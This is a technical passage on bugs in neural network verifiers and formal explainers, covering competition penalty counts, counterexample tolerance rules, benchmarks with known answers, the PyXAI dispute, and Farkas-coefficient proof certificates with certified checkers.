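Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The table compares these answers with the tools' correct answers.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect or no valid counterexample | Share of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
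| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

Agate is an early prototype, and its developer blames its penalties partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. This fits the results on the collision-avoidance networks, where other tools found 47 violations and Agate got 46 penalties and no credit for any counterexample. It had probably found most of the violations and recorded them wrongly. But on a benchmark of image-generating networks, Agate got 18 penalties on 21 properties. Other tools had proved eight of those properties, so at least five of the penalties must be for properties that hold.

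A low count is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. For most properties the organisers don't know the right answer, and they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports no violation if the range it found contains no forbidden output. Its developer says this method is unsound, yet 204 of these reports counted as correct. Agreement between tools is also less reassuring when they share code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in the library could give both tools the same false proof.

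### When a counterexample counts

One checks a counterexample by running the network on it. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. This tolerance can change the answer to the problem.

Suppose the claim is that the network admits every first-time applicant who passed the exam, has no work experience and has an average G of at least 0.50005. Their score is G − 0.5, which is at least 0.00005, so the claim is true and the original problem is unsatisfiable. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, the relaxed problem has a solution, because an average of 0.49995 is also allowed and gives a score of −0.00005. One tool could prove the claim while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

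In 2026 the organisers therefore required every submitted input to lie exactly within the stated region. They ignored the outputs that the tools reported and computed their own with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the recomputed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If it misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

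In the example, an average of exactly 0.50005 would be borderline. Two contradictory answers can therefore still earn points, but the tolerance no longer causes a tool to lose points for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact value that many verifiers reason about.

### Tests with known answers

One way to catch false proofs is to build problems whose answers are known in advance. A wrong answer then reveals a bug even if no other tool can solve the problem. SAT ReLU, the benchmark that turns random formulas into networks, contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables. But all these networks have a single hidden layer, so they cannot test a verifier's code for convolutions or attention.

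Trained networks are harder to use in this way. Most verifiers search for a counterexample before they try to prove anything, so a violation that is easy to find never tests the part of the program that constructs proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore trains networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and correct, robust answers for most other inputs, which makes the violations hard to find by following gradients. The benchmark has 26 networks, including vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark in which every property had a violation, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note.

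ACT's developers check the verifier without needing known answers. They run the network on sample inputs and compare the values inside the network with the bounds that the verifier has computed. A single value outside its bounds shows that something is wrong.

### The dispute over PyXAI

Explainers can have the same kinds of errors. The program PyXAI computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva checked its output against the definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations (AXps and CXps) and distinguished two kinds of failure. An explanation can fail to guarantee the prediction, as {E} does for the applicant with all four features true, or it can contain an unnecessary feature, as {E, F, W} does.

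In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug, which they fixed. When equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for each class, PyXAI's formula disagreed with the forest, and some explanations did not guarantee the prediction. The developers say such cases were infrequent in the study's results and would probably be rarer in larger forests.

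PyXAI's developers attribute most of the other discrepancies, especially the many explanations that were not minimal, to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the trees test, not from the patient's exact values. In the developers' example, a forest approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, PyXAI gives two explanations, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under the study's definition, the only AXp is "aged 25", so the explanation that mentions vaccination counts as an error. But that explanation is correct, and it also covers unvaccinated patients aged 40, to whom "aged 25" does not apply.

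The developers also object that the study left out the domain theory, their term for rules that exclude impossible inputs. Without these rules, a solver may allow for a patient who is over 30 but not over 5, and return an explanation that is wrong for every real patient. The developers say that two of the study's examples of incorrect contrastive explanations disappear when PyXAI uses the domain theory.

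The confirmed bug is enough to support the study's general point that formal guarantees matter only if somebody can check the explainer for bugs. Marques-Silva repeated this point in 2026. The failures of minimality are weaker evidence, because they were judged by a definition that PyXAI does not use. Still, a program is easy to misuse if its explanations can be wrong without an additional set of rules. Errors can also come from outside the explainer. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a fix for wrong predictions that began when XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, changed its interface.

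### What a certificate contains

Testing can find bugs in a verifier but cannot show that a particular proof is correct. Instead, the verifier can accompany each answer with a certificate that a much simpler program can check. If the property is violated, the counterexample is the certificate, but if it holds, the certificate has to rule out violations for infinitely many inputs.

For linear constraints, a short list of numbers is enough. Suppose W is now the number of years of work experience, from 0 to 2, and the hidden unit of the admissions network computes

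h = max(0, F − 0.5W − G).

The claim is that every first-time applicant who passed the exam and has an average of at least 0.6 gets in, whatever her experience. Her score is s = 0.5 − h, and a violation would need s ≤ 0. The unit's total, z = 1 − 0.5W − G, can be positive or negative, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If z is at least 0, then h = z, and a violation would have to satisfy all the constraints in this table:

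| Constraint | Written with ≤ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 0.6 | −G ≤ −0.6 | 1 |
| Experience is not negative | −W ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| h is at most 1 − 0.5W − G | h + 0.5W + G ≤ 1 | 1 |
| s is at least 0.5 − h | −h − s ≤ −0.5 | 1 |
| The network rejects her | s ≤ 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each inequality by the number in the last column and adding them up makes all the variables cancel. What remains is 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so no violation exists in this case. The multipliers are called Farkas coefficients. In general, for constraints Av ≤ b, they form a vector λ with

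λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Checking the vector takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding it takes a long calculation.

In the other case, z is at most 0 and h is 0. Adding h ≤ 0, −h − s ≤ −0.5 and s ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is again a contradiction. The full certificate is a tree with one split and a vector at each of its two leaves. The checker confirms that the split covers all possibilities, that each leaf uses only constraints that hold there, and that each vector produces a contradiction.

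*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates of this form for verifiers that split cases and solve linear problems. The verifier builds the tree as it searches and gets the vectors from its linear solver. The certificates use a variant of the lemma for equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. The vector combines these equations into a single equation that no values within the bounds satisfy.

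A certificate can also contain lemmas about the non-linear units. In the example, G ≥ 0.6 and W ≥ 0 imply z ≤ 0.4. A ReLU with an input of at most 0.4 has an output of at most 0.4, so h ≤ 0.4 and s ≥ 0.1, which proves the claim without a split. The certificate then needs a vector that proves the bound on z and a rule that derives the bound on h from it. *PICID* (2025) calls the bound on z the causing bound and the bound on h the derived bound. The derived bound is valid at the point in the tree where the verifier learned it and everywhere below that point.

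Certificates can also speed up the search. Suppose a leaf lies below 20 splits, but its contradiction uses the assumptions from only three. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) turns those three assumptions into a learned clause, as a SAT solver would, so the verifier can skip every other branch that contains all three.

### The cost of a proof

Checking a certificate is much simpler than finding it, because the checker only walks through the tree and combines equations. It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. But the certificate can be very large, because every leaf needs its own vector. A collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units and five outputs has 305 equations for its weighted sums alone. If the tree has a million leaves and the verifier stores one eight-byte number per equation at each leaf, the vectors take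 about 2.4 gigabytes. Leaving out zeros would save space, but a tree can also have far more than a million leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to make such proofs smaller.

Rounding errors in the verifier can also invalidate a certificate. If rounding has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. When the conclusion is right and only the vector is slightly inaccurate, Isac and colleagues propose passing the leaf to an SMT solver, which typically uses sound arithmetic. If that solver produces a proof, it can replace the faulty part of the certificate.

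The competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. They cite the work by Isac and colleagues and newer papers by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer and by Elboher and colleagues.

### Checking the checker

A checker is short, but it can contain bugs too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) use Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and aim to prove that the property has no counterexample whenever the checker accepts a certificate. The 2024 paper first proves a version of Farkas' lemma about systems of linear polynomials, because earlier work suggested that this version is easier to handle in a theorem prover. It then links the lemma to the verification problem and converts the verifier's vectors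 into the form the lemma requires.

Users then no longer have to trust the verifier, but they have to trust Imandra and the description of the problem. If somebody wrote "and" instead of "or" in the property, the certificate would pass the check but prove the wrong claim. A certificate about real numbers also wouldn't show that the network with the added 100,000,000 rejects everybody in single precision.

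### Certificates for explanations

An abductive explanation can also have a certificate. To certify {E, G} for the applicant with all four features true, an explainer has to show that these two features guarantee admission and that neither is enough alone. The first claim holds if the formula for a rejection has no solution when E and G are true, and a SAT solver can supply a proof of that. For the second claim, the explainer can supply the two rejected applicants that the deletion algorithm found when it tried to free each feature, and a checker can run the classifier on both.

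For a neural network, the proof of sufficiency would be a tree of case splits with Farkas coefficients. Marques-Silva mentions existing work on certifying logic-based explainers but considers it more important to show that publicly available explainers can have bugs. A certificate would not have revealed PyXAI's tie-breaking bug if the checker had used the same faulty formula. Catching that kind of error requires comparing the formula with the actual forest, including on inputs where the vote is tied.
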